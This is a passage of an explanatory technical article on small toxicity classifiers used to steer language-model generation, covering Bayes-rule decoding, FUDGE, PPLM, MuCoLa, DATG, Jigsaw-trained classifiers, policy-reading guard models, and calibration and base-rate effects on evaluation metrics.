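# Small language models as surrogate toxicity classifiers for steering text generation

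## What a surrogate toxicity classifier is and how it can steer a text generator

A surrogate toxicity classifier is a trained model that takes a text and returns a score for how toxic it is, which stands in for a human reader's judgement. Researchers use such classifiers to steer a second language model, the generator. The score changes what the generator writes as it writes, without changing the generator's parameters (the numbers that training sets). Steering is useful because language models learn from web text and sometimes continue a harmless opening with abuse. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, found this in all five models they tested, from GPT-1 with 117 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

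### How a generator produces text

Steering is possible because generation happens in small steps. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind many of the experiments in this field, has a vocabulary of over 50,000 of them. From the prefix, the unfinished text up to the current word, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the prefix and starts again. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product:

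$$P(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Here $x_{1:i-1}$ is the prefix before token $i$.

*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of generation methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), explains that always picking the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text. Many systems instead draw at random from the more likely tokens, such as the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. The same opening then leads to a different continuation each time, so a single continuation is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

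### A stand-in for the human reader

A binary classifier sorts texts into two classes, here toxic and non-toxic. It usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the text is toxic. They then choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which a text counts as toxic.

Some properties of text can be checked without a surrogate. When Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, steered GPT-2 towards completing rhymed couplets, a short rule-based program could check metre, rhyme and sentence ending. No such program exists for toxicity. Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, say they trained a surrogate to supply a learned score because they could not write the property down explicitly. The nearest thing to a formula is a list of banned words, which achieves little. When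 Gehman and colleagues barred GPT-2 from producing any word on a public list of profanity and slurs, the share of non-toxic openings that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell only from 48 to 43 per cent. They graded toxicity with Google Jigsaw's online scorer, Perspective API, which has biases of its own.

Human raters are far too slow to steer a text generator directly. Yang and Klein's method scores the 200 most likely candidates for each next token, so a 20-token continuation would require 4,000 ratings, all of unfinished sentences. Some steering methods also need the gradient of the toxicity score, which shows how to change the generator's internal numbers slightly to lower the score fastest. The gradient can be calculated for a neural network, because it is built from differentiable functions, but not for a human rating. The classifier instead learns from human judgements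 during training, usually from the Jigsaw comments, public sets of online comments that human raters labelled for toxicity.

These classifiers are often described as small, but their size relative to the generator varies widely. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steered a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters with a single linear layer of about 1,000 parameters. That layer takes the generator's internal vectors as input, so the generator has already done most of the computation. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier of 1.3 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of its 110-million-parameter generator.

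### The common idea: Bayes' rule

Write $a$ for the property "non-toxic". The generator supplies $P(x)$, the probability of a text. The goal is $P(x\mid a)$, the distribution that would remain if someone removed the toxic texts and left the relative odds of all the others alone. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid x)\,P(x)}{P(a)}\;\propto\;P(a\mid x)\,P(x)$$

The denominator $P(a)$ is the share of the generator's output that is non-toxic. It is the same for every text, so it only rescales the result. The other two factors, which are multiplied together, come from separate models. One is the generator's probability for the text, and the other is the classifier's probability that the text is non-toxic, which is one minus its toxicity score. Dathathri and colleagues start from this formulation. It is useful in practice because one team can train the generator, another can train the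 classifier, and a third can combine them without retraining either.

Yang and Klein apply the rule to each token in turn:

$$P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1},a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$$

The first factor on the right is now the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic, given that it begins with this prefix. The classifier therefore has to score a prefix by its likely continuations.

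Take the prefix "My neighbour is a" and suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Generator's probability | Classifier's probability of "non-toxic" | Product | Steered probability | Steered probability, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| teacher | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| bit | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

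The products add up to 0.475, and dividing each by that total gives the fifth column. The probability of "idiot" falls from one in two to about one in nine. "Bit" gets a middling score because it could lead to "a bit shy" or to something much worse, but its probability still rises because that of "idiot" falls so much.

The last column shows the effect of steering strength, which sets how much weight the classifier's score gets relative to the generator's own probabilities. In this example, the strength is an exponent on the classifier's probability. A strength of 0 leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged, 1 gives Bayes' rule, and 2 nearly eliminates "idiot". Yang and Klein leave this setting out, noting that it is trivial to add but departs from Bayes' rule. Dathathri and colleagues present adjustable strength as a main advantage of their method.

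The rule is exact only if the classifier's score is the true probability for text from this particular generator. A classifier trained on online comments only estimates that probability, and its errors carry over into the product. For example, a veiled insult with a "non-toxic" score of 0.95 keeps nearly all of its original weight. Multiplication also makes tokens with low "non-toxic" scores less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Yang and Klein say that their method cannot guarantee the property it aims for.

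### Where the score can act

The table shows the most direct option, changing the next-token probabilities. In practice, programs add logarithms because this is numerically safer than multiplying small numbers. The method needs only logits from the generator, and a user can swap in a larger generator as long as it splits text into the same tokens.

A second option is to change the generator's hidden states, the internal vectors that it computes from the prefix and uses again for every later token. Dathathri and colleagues compute how the classifier's log-probability of the wanted property responds to small changes in these vectors, move the vectors a few steps in the favourable direction, and then let the generator compute new logits. Bayes' rule is still at work here. In logarithms it reads

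$$\log P(x\mid a)=\log P(a\mid x)+\log P(x)+\text{constant}$$

so they add a second push, towards text that the unmodified generator would find likely. Without that push the output soon degenerates into strings that score well with the classifier and make no sense to a reader.

The score can also act on a whole draft. Cardei and colleagues use a discrete diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked sequence and fills it in over many passes, any of which can revise the entire sequence. They set a toxicity threshold and, during generation, look for the smallest change to the model's token probabilities that brings the decoded text under it, rather than weighting those probabilities by the score as Bayes' rule would.

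### The standard test and its measures

Most of the results in this field come from one test set, RealToxicityPrompts. To build it, Gehman and colleagues took English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of toxicity. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, which gave about 100,000 prompts averaging 12 tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. Toxic sentences are rare online, so sampling equally from each band deliberately made the set much more toxic than ordinary web text.

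The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the grader scores them all. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5. (The original definition also counts a score of exactly 0.5, which makes no practical difference.) An invented example with three prompts and four continuations per prompt shows the arithmetic.

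| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.12, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.10, 0.04, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.22 | no |
| C | 0.71, 0.55, 0.90, 0.33 | 0.90 | yes |

Average maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.22 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.58. Toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67.

The violation rate is the share of all generated texts that score above the toxicity threshold. In the table, four of the twelve texts exceed 0.5, a rate of 33 per cent. Five exceed 0.25 and one exceeds 0.75, so a violation rate means little without its threshold. The rate also varies with the threshold in real output. Cardei and colleagues ran unsteered GPT-2 on 1,000 samples with toxic prompts, scored the output with a surrogate model, and report violation rates of 33.2, 21.6 and 13.1 per cent at thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

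The measures based on 25 tries describe a near-worst case. On non-toxic prompts in 2020, GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. GPT-3, over a thousand times larger, had almost the same scores, 0.52 and 0.50. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2 would reach a toxicity probability of 0.48 with only about 2.6 per cent of its outputs being toxic, because $1-(1-0.026)^{25}\approx 0.48$. Prompts differ in risk, so the true rate is higher, but it can still be far below one half.

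Steering can also ruin the prose, so papers report perplexity next to toxicity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference language model:

$$\text{perplexity}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{\text{ref}}(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. The value depends on the reference model, so the figures from Dathathri and colleagues, who used the original GPT, can't be compared directly with those from Cardei and colleagues, who used GPT-2-XL. Dull, repetitive text can have very low perplexity. Yang and Klein also found that good writing can score very badly, with a mean of 334 for Shakespeare's own couplet endings against 44 for lines by GPT-2.

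### Filtering and retraining as alternatives

The simplest alternative to steering is to let the generator finish, score the text, and discard it if it fails. This works better when the generator often produces acceptable text by chance. Dathathri and colleagues tested a version of this with unsteered GPT-2, picking the best of several finished samples. For topic control, where on-topic text is rare, picking the best sample raised the share that human raters found on topic from 11.1 to 15.8 per cent, while steering the hidden states raised it to 46.9 per cent. For positive or negative sentiment, where the wanted text appears by chance more often, picking the best sample did about as well as steering (41.5 against 39.6 per cent).

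Toxicity resembles the sentiment case, since most output is already acceptable. At the 21.6 per cent violation rate that Cardei and colleagues measured for GPT-2, a filter would need about 1.3 drafts for each accepted text if all prompts were equally risky. Some prompts would need many more. Filtering is therefore a serious alternative to steering for short texts, but it is wasteful for long ones, where a single bad sentence means discarding the entire draft. It also offers no protection against the classifier's errors, because a toxic text that the classifier scores as acceptable will pass a filter as easily as it passes a steering method built on the same score.

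Retraining changes the generator itself. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23, again as measured by Perspective API. The extra computation is needed only once, and the retrained model then runs at its normal speed. But training on a new collection of documents also shifts the model towards whatever else those documents have in common, which Yang and Klein give as one reason for not retraining the generator. Wang and colleagues note that the computation required is a further obstacle for the largest models.

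In the same comparison, the hidden-state method of Dathathri and colleagues reached 0.17, the lowest figure. It took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. A smaller sample is less likely to include a toxic continuation, which may explain part of the method's lead over retraining.

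## Fine-tuning GPT-Neo on the Jigsaw comments

A steering method can be no better than the classifier it relies on. Cardei and colleagues used a typical one, with 1.3 billion parameters, to keep their generator under a toxicity threshold. They started with GPT-Neo, an open language model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller set of labelled examples so that it learned to judge toxicity.

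### The comments and their labels

The examples came from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, which Jigsaw ran on Kaggle until March 2018. The training file contains 159,571 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Human raters judged each comment against six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A comment can have several labels, but about 90 per cent have none.

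Cardei and colleagues merged these columns into one, with the values toxic and non-toxic, but don't state the rule they used. The obvious rule counts a comment as toxic if it has at least one label, which gives 16,225 toxic comments, or 10.2 per cent. The "toxic" column alone marks 15,294 comments as toxic, so the choice of rule changes the class of about 900 comments.

Merging the labels into one makes the rare labels usable, since only 478 comments are labeled "threat". It also discards severity, because a death threat and a mild insult both become a 1. The classifier learns only to estimate how likely raters are to label a text toxic. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the text is very likely to be labeled toxic, but it may only be rude.

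### From a comment to a score

As a language model, GPT-Neo ends in a layer that turns its internal vector for the current token into logits for the next one. To make a classifier, programmers usually replace that layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. GPT-Neo reads from left to right, and its vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The last token's vector, $h_n$, is the only one that reflects the whole comment, so the new layer takes it as input:

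$$z=w\cdot h_n+b,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this version of GPT-Neo, $h_n$ is a list of 2,048 numbers. The layer multiplies each number by a learned weight in $w$, sums the results and adds a constant $b$. The second formula maps this sum to a toxicity score, $p$, between 0 and 1. The new layer has only about 2,000 parameters, but fine-tuning normally adjusts the rest of the model too, so that its internal vectors come to separate toxic from harmless text.

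Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss, which it tries to make as small as possible. The standard choice for two classes is binary cross-entropy:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[y_j\log p_j+(1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of comments, $p_j$ is the score of comment $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if its label is toxic and 0 if not. For a toxic comment, only the first term is nonzero. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes add by far the most to the total. The derivative of one comment's loss with respect to $z$ is $p-y$. For a toxic comment with a score of 0.1, this is −0.9, so the next training step pushes $z$ up strongly. Once the score reaches 0.99, the comment has almost no further influence on training.

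Cross-entropy is also the reason why users can hope to read the score as a probability. Imagine a group of comments that the model can't tell apart, of which a share $q$ is toxic. If they all get the same score $p$, their average loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. The best the classifier can do is to return the share of toxic comments among those that look alike to it. That share comes from the training data, however, and can be quite different in the text that the classifier scores later.

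Cardei and colleagues name only the classifier's model, its dataset and the merging of labels. They don't specify the classification layer or the loss, so the formulas above show standard practice and may differ from what they did. They also leave out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the split between training and test comments, the balance of toxic and harmless examples, and the classifier's accuracy. The missing accuracy is the most serious gap, because their violation rates depend on the classifier's scores and a reader can't tell how often those scores are wrong.

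### An encoder trained for the same task

*Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024), which introduces a steering method called DATG, describes a better-documented classifier. The team started from bge-large-en-v1.5, an encoder with about 335 million parameters. An encoder reads text in both directions and turns it into vectors, but doesn't generate text. They added a classification layer and fine-tuned the model on 42,768 Jigsaw comments, half of them toxic. They trained it on 90 per cent of the data for 20 passes, in batches of 32 comments, with a learning rate (which scales each adjustment) of 0.00001. The reported accuracy is 93.39 per cent.

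Balancing the data makes that accuracy easier to interpret. A program that labelled every comment harmless would be right 90 per cent of the time on the original file, but only 50 per cent of the time on a balanced set.

DATG uses the classifier indirectly. For each prompt, the generator first writes 30 draft continuations, and the classifier scores each one. DATG then identifies the ten words most closely tied to toxic drafts and the ten most closely tied to harmless ones. The generator writes the text again with the logits of the harmless words raised by 4 and those of the toxic words lowered by 6, which divides the odds of a toxic word by about 400. DATG was tested on five generators with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the average Perspective API score fell from 0.35 to 0.23. On 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, where there was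 less toxicity to remove, it fell from 0.13 to 0.11. A classifier of this quality can evidently reduce toxicity as measured by another grader, at least when it scores whole drafts.

### How many alarms are correct

An accuracy of 93 per cent on a balanced set doesn't mean that 93 per cent of the classifier's alarms will be correct in use. Suppose that it flags 93 per cent of toxic texts and passes 93 per cent of harmless ones. (The DATG team give only the overall accuracy, so the even split is an assumption.) The share of alarms that are correct is called precision, and it depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all texts that are toxic:

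$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.93\,\pi}{0.93\,\pi+0.07\,(1-\pi)}$$

For 10,000 texts the numbers work out as follows.

| Share of toxic texts | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,650 of 5,000 | 350 of 5,000 | 93% |
| 10% | 930 of 1,000 | 630 of 9,000 | 60% |
| 3% | 279 of 300 | 679 of 9,700 | 29% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row. As toxic texts become rarer, the 7 per cent of harmless texts that it wrongly flags come to outnumber the toxic ones it catches. A base rate of 10 per cent is close to that of the Jigsaw file. A rate of 3 per cent is plausible for a generator with ordinary prompts, since GPT-2's results in 2020 implied about 2.6 per cent, assuming equal risk. At 3 per cent, roughly seven in ten flagged texts would be harmless.

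While a false alarm in content moderation can remove somebody's comment, in steering it pushes the generator away from harmless wording. This error is hard to notice because nobody sees the sentence that would otherwise have appeared. False alarms also distort violation rates. In the last row, the classifier flags 958 of 10,000 texts, so the measured rate is 9.6 per cent when the true rate is 3 per cent. A generator that never wrote anything toxic would still have a measured violation rate of 7 per cent.

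### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but lets more toxic texts through, so the right setting depends on which error does more harm. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of missing a toxic text and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging a text with toxicity probability $p$ is the better choice when $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ is greater than $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, which means when

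$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is three times as bad, it is 0.25, and if a false alarm is three times as bad, it is 0.75. Cardei and colleagues tested these three thresholds, although they didn't derive them by weighing the two errors.

The formula works only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that about a quarter of the texts it scores at 0.25 really are toxic, and likewise for other scores. A classifier can rank texts almost perfectly and still fail this test. Balancing the training data is enough to cause a failure, because cross-entropy fits the scores to whatever mixture the classifier sees in training. If only the proportions of toxic and harmless text differ between training and use, Bayes' rule gives a correction for the odds:

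$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}}=\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

If a classifier is trained on balanced data and used where 10 per cent of texts are toxic, the correction divides the odds by nine. A score of 0.5 then means a probability of 0.10 that the text is toxic, and a text must score 0.90 to have an even chance of being toxic. At a base rate of 3 per cent, it must score 0.97. If Cardei and colleagues had trained on the original Jigsaw mixture, a score of 0.5 would need almost no correction at a base rate of 10 per cent. They don't report the balance of their training data, so the odds of toxicity implied by their thresholds are uncertain by a factor of up to about nine.

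Calibration matters even for methods that have no threshold. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives two candidate words toxicity scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Their "non-toxic" probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, so multiplying by them favours the milder word by a factor of 1.8. Correcting for a base rate of 10 per cent changes the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.99 and reduces the factor to 1.1. Balancing the training data without this correction therefore makes steering stronger than Bayes' rule implies, even with the steering strength set to 1.

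### Human comments and machine drafts

The correction can't help when the texts are different. Wikipedia editors on a talk page mostly address each other, and their abuse tends to be direct. In the standard test, a generator continues sentences from web pages, so its output includes news reports, fiction and quoted speech. A court report that quotes a threat shares much of its vocabulary with a comment that makes one. The labels also contain the raters' errors, such as mislabeling text in some dialects and harmless mentions of identity groups. Hateful text without offensive words is common enough that researchers have built a separate training set for it, ToxiGen.

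High accuracy on held-out Jigsaw comments can't rule out these problems, because the test comments come from the same talk pages as the training comments. To measure how well the classifier judges a particular generator's output, someone would have to label a sample of it by hand.

Another mismatch arises because many steering methods score text before it is complete. A classifier trained on whole comments scores "My neighbour is a complete" as if the writer had stopped there, but steering requires a prediction of how the sentence will probably end. GPT-Neo computes a vector at every position, so each prefix could be scored with little extra computation. But the usual training procedure compares only the score at the end of each comment with a label, so the classifier isn't directly trained to score prefixes. For this reason, Yang and Klein trained the classifier in FUDGE on prefixes, and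 Reward-Augmented Decoding later did the same.

DATG has a milder version of the problem. Its drafts have at most 32 tokens and often stop mid-sentence, but most of the content is there when the classifier scores them. Cardei and colleagues also score a full-length sequence at each pass, but the early sequences are rough drafts. While the program searches for a less toxic version, it gives the classifier weighted blends of possible tokens instead of definite words. Wikipedia comments contain nothing like these rough drafts or blends.

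### Compact classifiers that read a written rule

The GPT-Neo classifier has a single definition of toxicity built into its parameters, so changing it requires new labels and retraining. Several newer classifiers instead take the definition as part of their input. *CoPE* (2025) introduced a small language model that evaluates content against any policy the user supplies. Mistral AI released another, Shieldstral, on 4 August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the GPT-Neo classifier, but runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*.

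Each request to Shieldstral contains an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to judge. The model then computes logits for its next token as any language model does, and the program reads only those for "yes" and "no":

$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{z_{\text{yes}}}$ turns this into the earlier formula for $p$, with $z=z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}$. Shieldstral therefore needs no separate classification layer, and its developers could train it with ordinary cross-entropy on a one-word answer.

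*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.1 million training samples: 45.2 million text samples from open datasets on toxicity, hate speech and related subjects, 4.4 million synthetic texts, and 4.5 million samples that include images. The total overstates the number of distinct texts, because the team paired the same text with several questions and repeated the samples whose answer is "yes". The pairing forces the model to use the question instead of reacting to anything alarming. For example, a message that proposes setting a house on fire gets a "yes" to a question about physical violence and a "no" to one about a different kind of harm. For the synthetic texts, a large language model rewrote harmless texts to break one rule without breaking a closely related one.

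The team also had a language model check the labels in the open datasets, and removed samples where it disagreed with them. This removes labeling mistakes, but it could also remove difficult cases where the human raters noticed something the model missed.

The results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches), so a score is high only when both are high. The most informative comparisons are with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OmniGuard, which came second on images.

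| Test | Shieldstral, 3 billion parameters | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety, average | 84.9% | 84.9% (GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion) |
| Unfamiliar rules | 91.3% | 94.1% (GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion) |
| Images, with or without text | 83.8% | 77.6% (OmniGuard, 7 billion) |

Much of the ability to follow unfamiliar rules comes from the synthetic pairs. On a validation set for this skill, a version trained only on the open datasets had an F1 of 61.1 per cent. It was usually right when it flagged a text, but it caught only 46 per cent of violations. Adding the synthetic data raised F1 to 84.4 per cent, and averaging the parameters of several trained versions raised it to 88.7. However, language models also wrote the texts for the final test of this skill. Calvi and colleagues used different models and categories from those in training, which rules out simple memorisation, but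 the score of 91.3 per cent still measures how well the classifier reproduces distinctions drawn by language models, and real posts may be harder to classify.

These F1 figures can't be compared with the bge-large classifier's 93.39 per cent accuracy, because F1 changes with the base rate. The classifier in the worked example, which correctly labels 93 per cent of toxic texts and 93 per cent of non-toxic texts, has an F1 of 93 per cent on a balanced set, 73 per cent when a tenth of the texts are toxic, and 44 per cent when 3 per cent are. Mistral AI describes Shieldstral's score as calibrated, but the F1 results use a fixed threshold of 0.5 and don't test that claim. The repeated "yes" samples make it doubtful that the scores match the base rate of any real stream of text.

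PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, is an even smaller model of this type. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) announced on 6 October that it was joining the collection of safety models kept by ROOST, a non-profit that provides open safety tools. PolicyLM reads a policy and scores each of several categories from 0 to 1 in one pass, which they say is fast enough for live chat. The announcement gives no accuracy or F1 figures.

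For a smaller related model with 1 billion parameters, Baseten's hosting page, *PolicyLM-1B*, recommends a threshold of 0.46 for the built-in categories but only 0.115 for categories that users write themselves. Scores for custom categories cluster at the low end, so the default threshold of 0.5 would miss too many violations. For users who want fewer false alarms, the page recommends 0.59 and 0.435 instead. It also warns that the model decides mostly from the content and doesn't apply each clause of a policy closely, so editing one clause may not change the verdict.

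Neither Shieldstral's developers nor the announcement of PolicyLM-1.7B reports a steering test. Calvi and colleagues evaluated Shieldstral only as a classifier, Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card presents it as a guardrail for moderation, and Ponak and colleagues recommend PolicyLM for chat, game lobbies and direct messages. Shieldstral does meet some of the requirements for steering. Its parameters are public and its score is continuous, so a program can compute the score's gradient. Its training data also includes answers written by language models, so it should classify machine-written text better than a classifier trained only on Wikipedia comments.

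The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists the need for a complete output as one of two main limitations of existing guard models, because it makes them unsuitable for checking text as it is generated. Speed is another obstacle, since a model of 3 billion parameters would have to run each of FUDGE's 4,000 evaluations for one 20-token continuation. A policy with several categories multiplies the work if each category needs its own question. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a trial of Shieldstral on Bluesky posts in which the researchers asked ten questions about every post, one for each type of harm. At that rate, the same continuation would take 40,000 evaluations.

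## PPLM and MuCoLa: following the classifier's gradient

Each of FUDGE's thousands of classifier evaluations scores only one candidate word. A gradient provides much more information, because a single backward pass computes how the classifier's score would change with each number in the calculation. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), the hidden-state method that Dathathri and colleagues published in December 2019, uses this information to adjust the generator's stored record of the prefix before each new token. MuCoLa, from 2022, uses it to adjust a complete continuation repeatedly. Both methods' toxicity tests used versions of GPT-2 with fewer than a billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of 2026.

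### One decoding step in PPLM

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every token in each of its layers. When the network processes a later token, the match between that token and each earlier token's key determines how much of the corresponding value enters the calculation. Programs cache the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache, so Dathathri and colleagues edit the cache and leave the rest of the generator unchanged. In their GPT-2, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, each token adds about 49,000 numbers to the cache.

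To choose one token, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the generator on the prefix and obtains the usual next-token probabilities, $p$.
2. The classifier's input should include the next token, which doesn't exist yet. The program therefore takes the embeddings of all tokens (the vectors that represent them at the network's input), averages them with $p$ as weights, and runs this blend through the generator as if it were a word.
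3. It averages the generator's output vectors for the prefix and the blend. The classifier, a single linear layer, turns this average into a probability that the text is non-toxic.
4. A backward pass gives the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the cache, and the program moves the cache a little in that direction.
5. After several rounds of scoring and moving (ten in the toxicity test), it runs the generator with the edited cache and samples from the ten most likely tokens.

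Let $H$ be the cache and $\Delta H$ the change to it, which starts at zero. Each round applies

$$\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^{\gamma}},\qquad g=\nabla_{\Delta H}\log P(a\mid H+\Delta H)$$

where $a$ is still the property "non-toxic" and $\alpha$ is the step size, which acts as the steering strength. The toxicity test used $\alpha=0.02$ and $\gamma=1$. With $\gamma=1$, the division by the gradient's length gives every step the same size, however toxic or harmless the text is at that point. The edited cache also carries over to the next token, so the changes accumulate. Reversing the sign of the step would make the output more toxic, a risk that Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge.

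Two further terms protect fluency. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the edited and the original next-token probabilities, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It enters the gradient with a weight of 0.01. The second, called fusion, acts after the edit. If $\tilde p$ stands for the probabilities from the edited cache, the program samples from

$$p_{\text{final}}(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\tilde p(v)^{0.9}\,p(v)^{0.1}$$

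where $v$ is a token and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that editing the cache lowers "idiot" from 0.50 to 0.10 after "My neighbour is a", and raises "teacher" from 0.30 to 0.60 and "bit" from 0.20 to 0.30. Fusion brings "idiot" back up to 0.12. This is a weak safeguard. A token to which the original generator gives a probability of one in a million loses only about three quarters of its weight through the second factor.

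Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a plain-language account of the method, gives "great great great great great" as an example of text optimised for positive sentiment alone. The safeguards prevent such repetition only when the steering is moderate. In one series, Dathathri and colleagues steered a text about potatoes towards a list of science words, changing only the step size. The text was still grammatical at 0.04, but at 0.05, five times the usual setting for topics, it broke down into repetitions of "experiment", a word on the list.

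Even at normal strength, steering made the text less fluent without raising its perplexity. When the team steered for sentiment without choosing among several samples, human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, while perplexity went from 42.1 to 41.8.

### The original detoxification test

For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained the linear layer on the comments from Jigsaw's Kaggle challenge. They then compared steered and unsteered GPT-2 on 13 prompts. Three were single words naming an ethnic or religious group ("Asians", "Jews" and "Blacks"), and ten were adversarial triggers, near-meaningless strings that an attack program had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. For each prompt, the team collected 50 texts with steering and 50 without, and four volunteers labelled them toxic or non-toxic. The team kept the first sample each time, so the results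 reflect the gradient steps alone.

| Prompt | Toxic without steering | Toxic with PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |

The effect on the triggers is far too large to be chance, and it held for all ten. It was also measured with human labels, which makes it stronger evidence than a fall in a classifier's score. But a trigger is a finely tuned string that works through the keys and values it leaves in the cache. PPLM changes those keys and values, and almost any change to them might break the trigger. A control with random changes of the same size would have shown whether the classifier's gradient caused the effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

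The evidence is weak for ordinary prompts, which are closer to normal use. None of the three differences is statistically significant, and in one of them the steered texts were toxic more often. In total, 15 of 150 texts were toxic without steering and 10 of 150 with it. Confirming a real difference of that size would take roughly a thousand texts per condition. Dathathri and colleagues nevertheless write that the method "works well" on both kinds of prompt. They report no fluency ratings for this test, so its effect on fluency is unknown. A later experiment by Gehman and colleagues is better evidence that PPLM helps with ordinary text. It reached a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, although Perspective API supplied the labels.

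### MuCoLa: a whole continuation at once

PPLM can't revise a token after sampling it, and it has no threshold score at which it stops steering. Cardei and colleagues (2025), who used PPLM as a baseline for their own method of projecting text onto a constraint, object that it shifts the output without reliably enforcing a limit. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) had already addressed both problems with MuCoLa, in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*. MuCoLa represents the whole continuation as a sequence of embeddings, one per token, and revises them all repeatedly until the text is both likely and below a toxicity threshold.

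Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the continuation, $f(y)$ its toxicity score and $\varepsilon$ the threshold. The aim is to draw

$$y\sim P(y\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(y)\le\varepsilon$$

Under a threshold of 0.01, texts with scores of 0.001 and 0.009 are both acceptable, and only the generator's probability determines which one ranks higher. Bayes' rule would still favour the text with the lower score.

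To make the problem suitable for gradients, Kumar and colleagues combine the two requirements in one quantity, called the energy, which the program tries to keep low:

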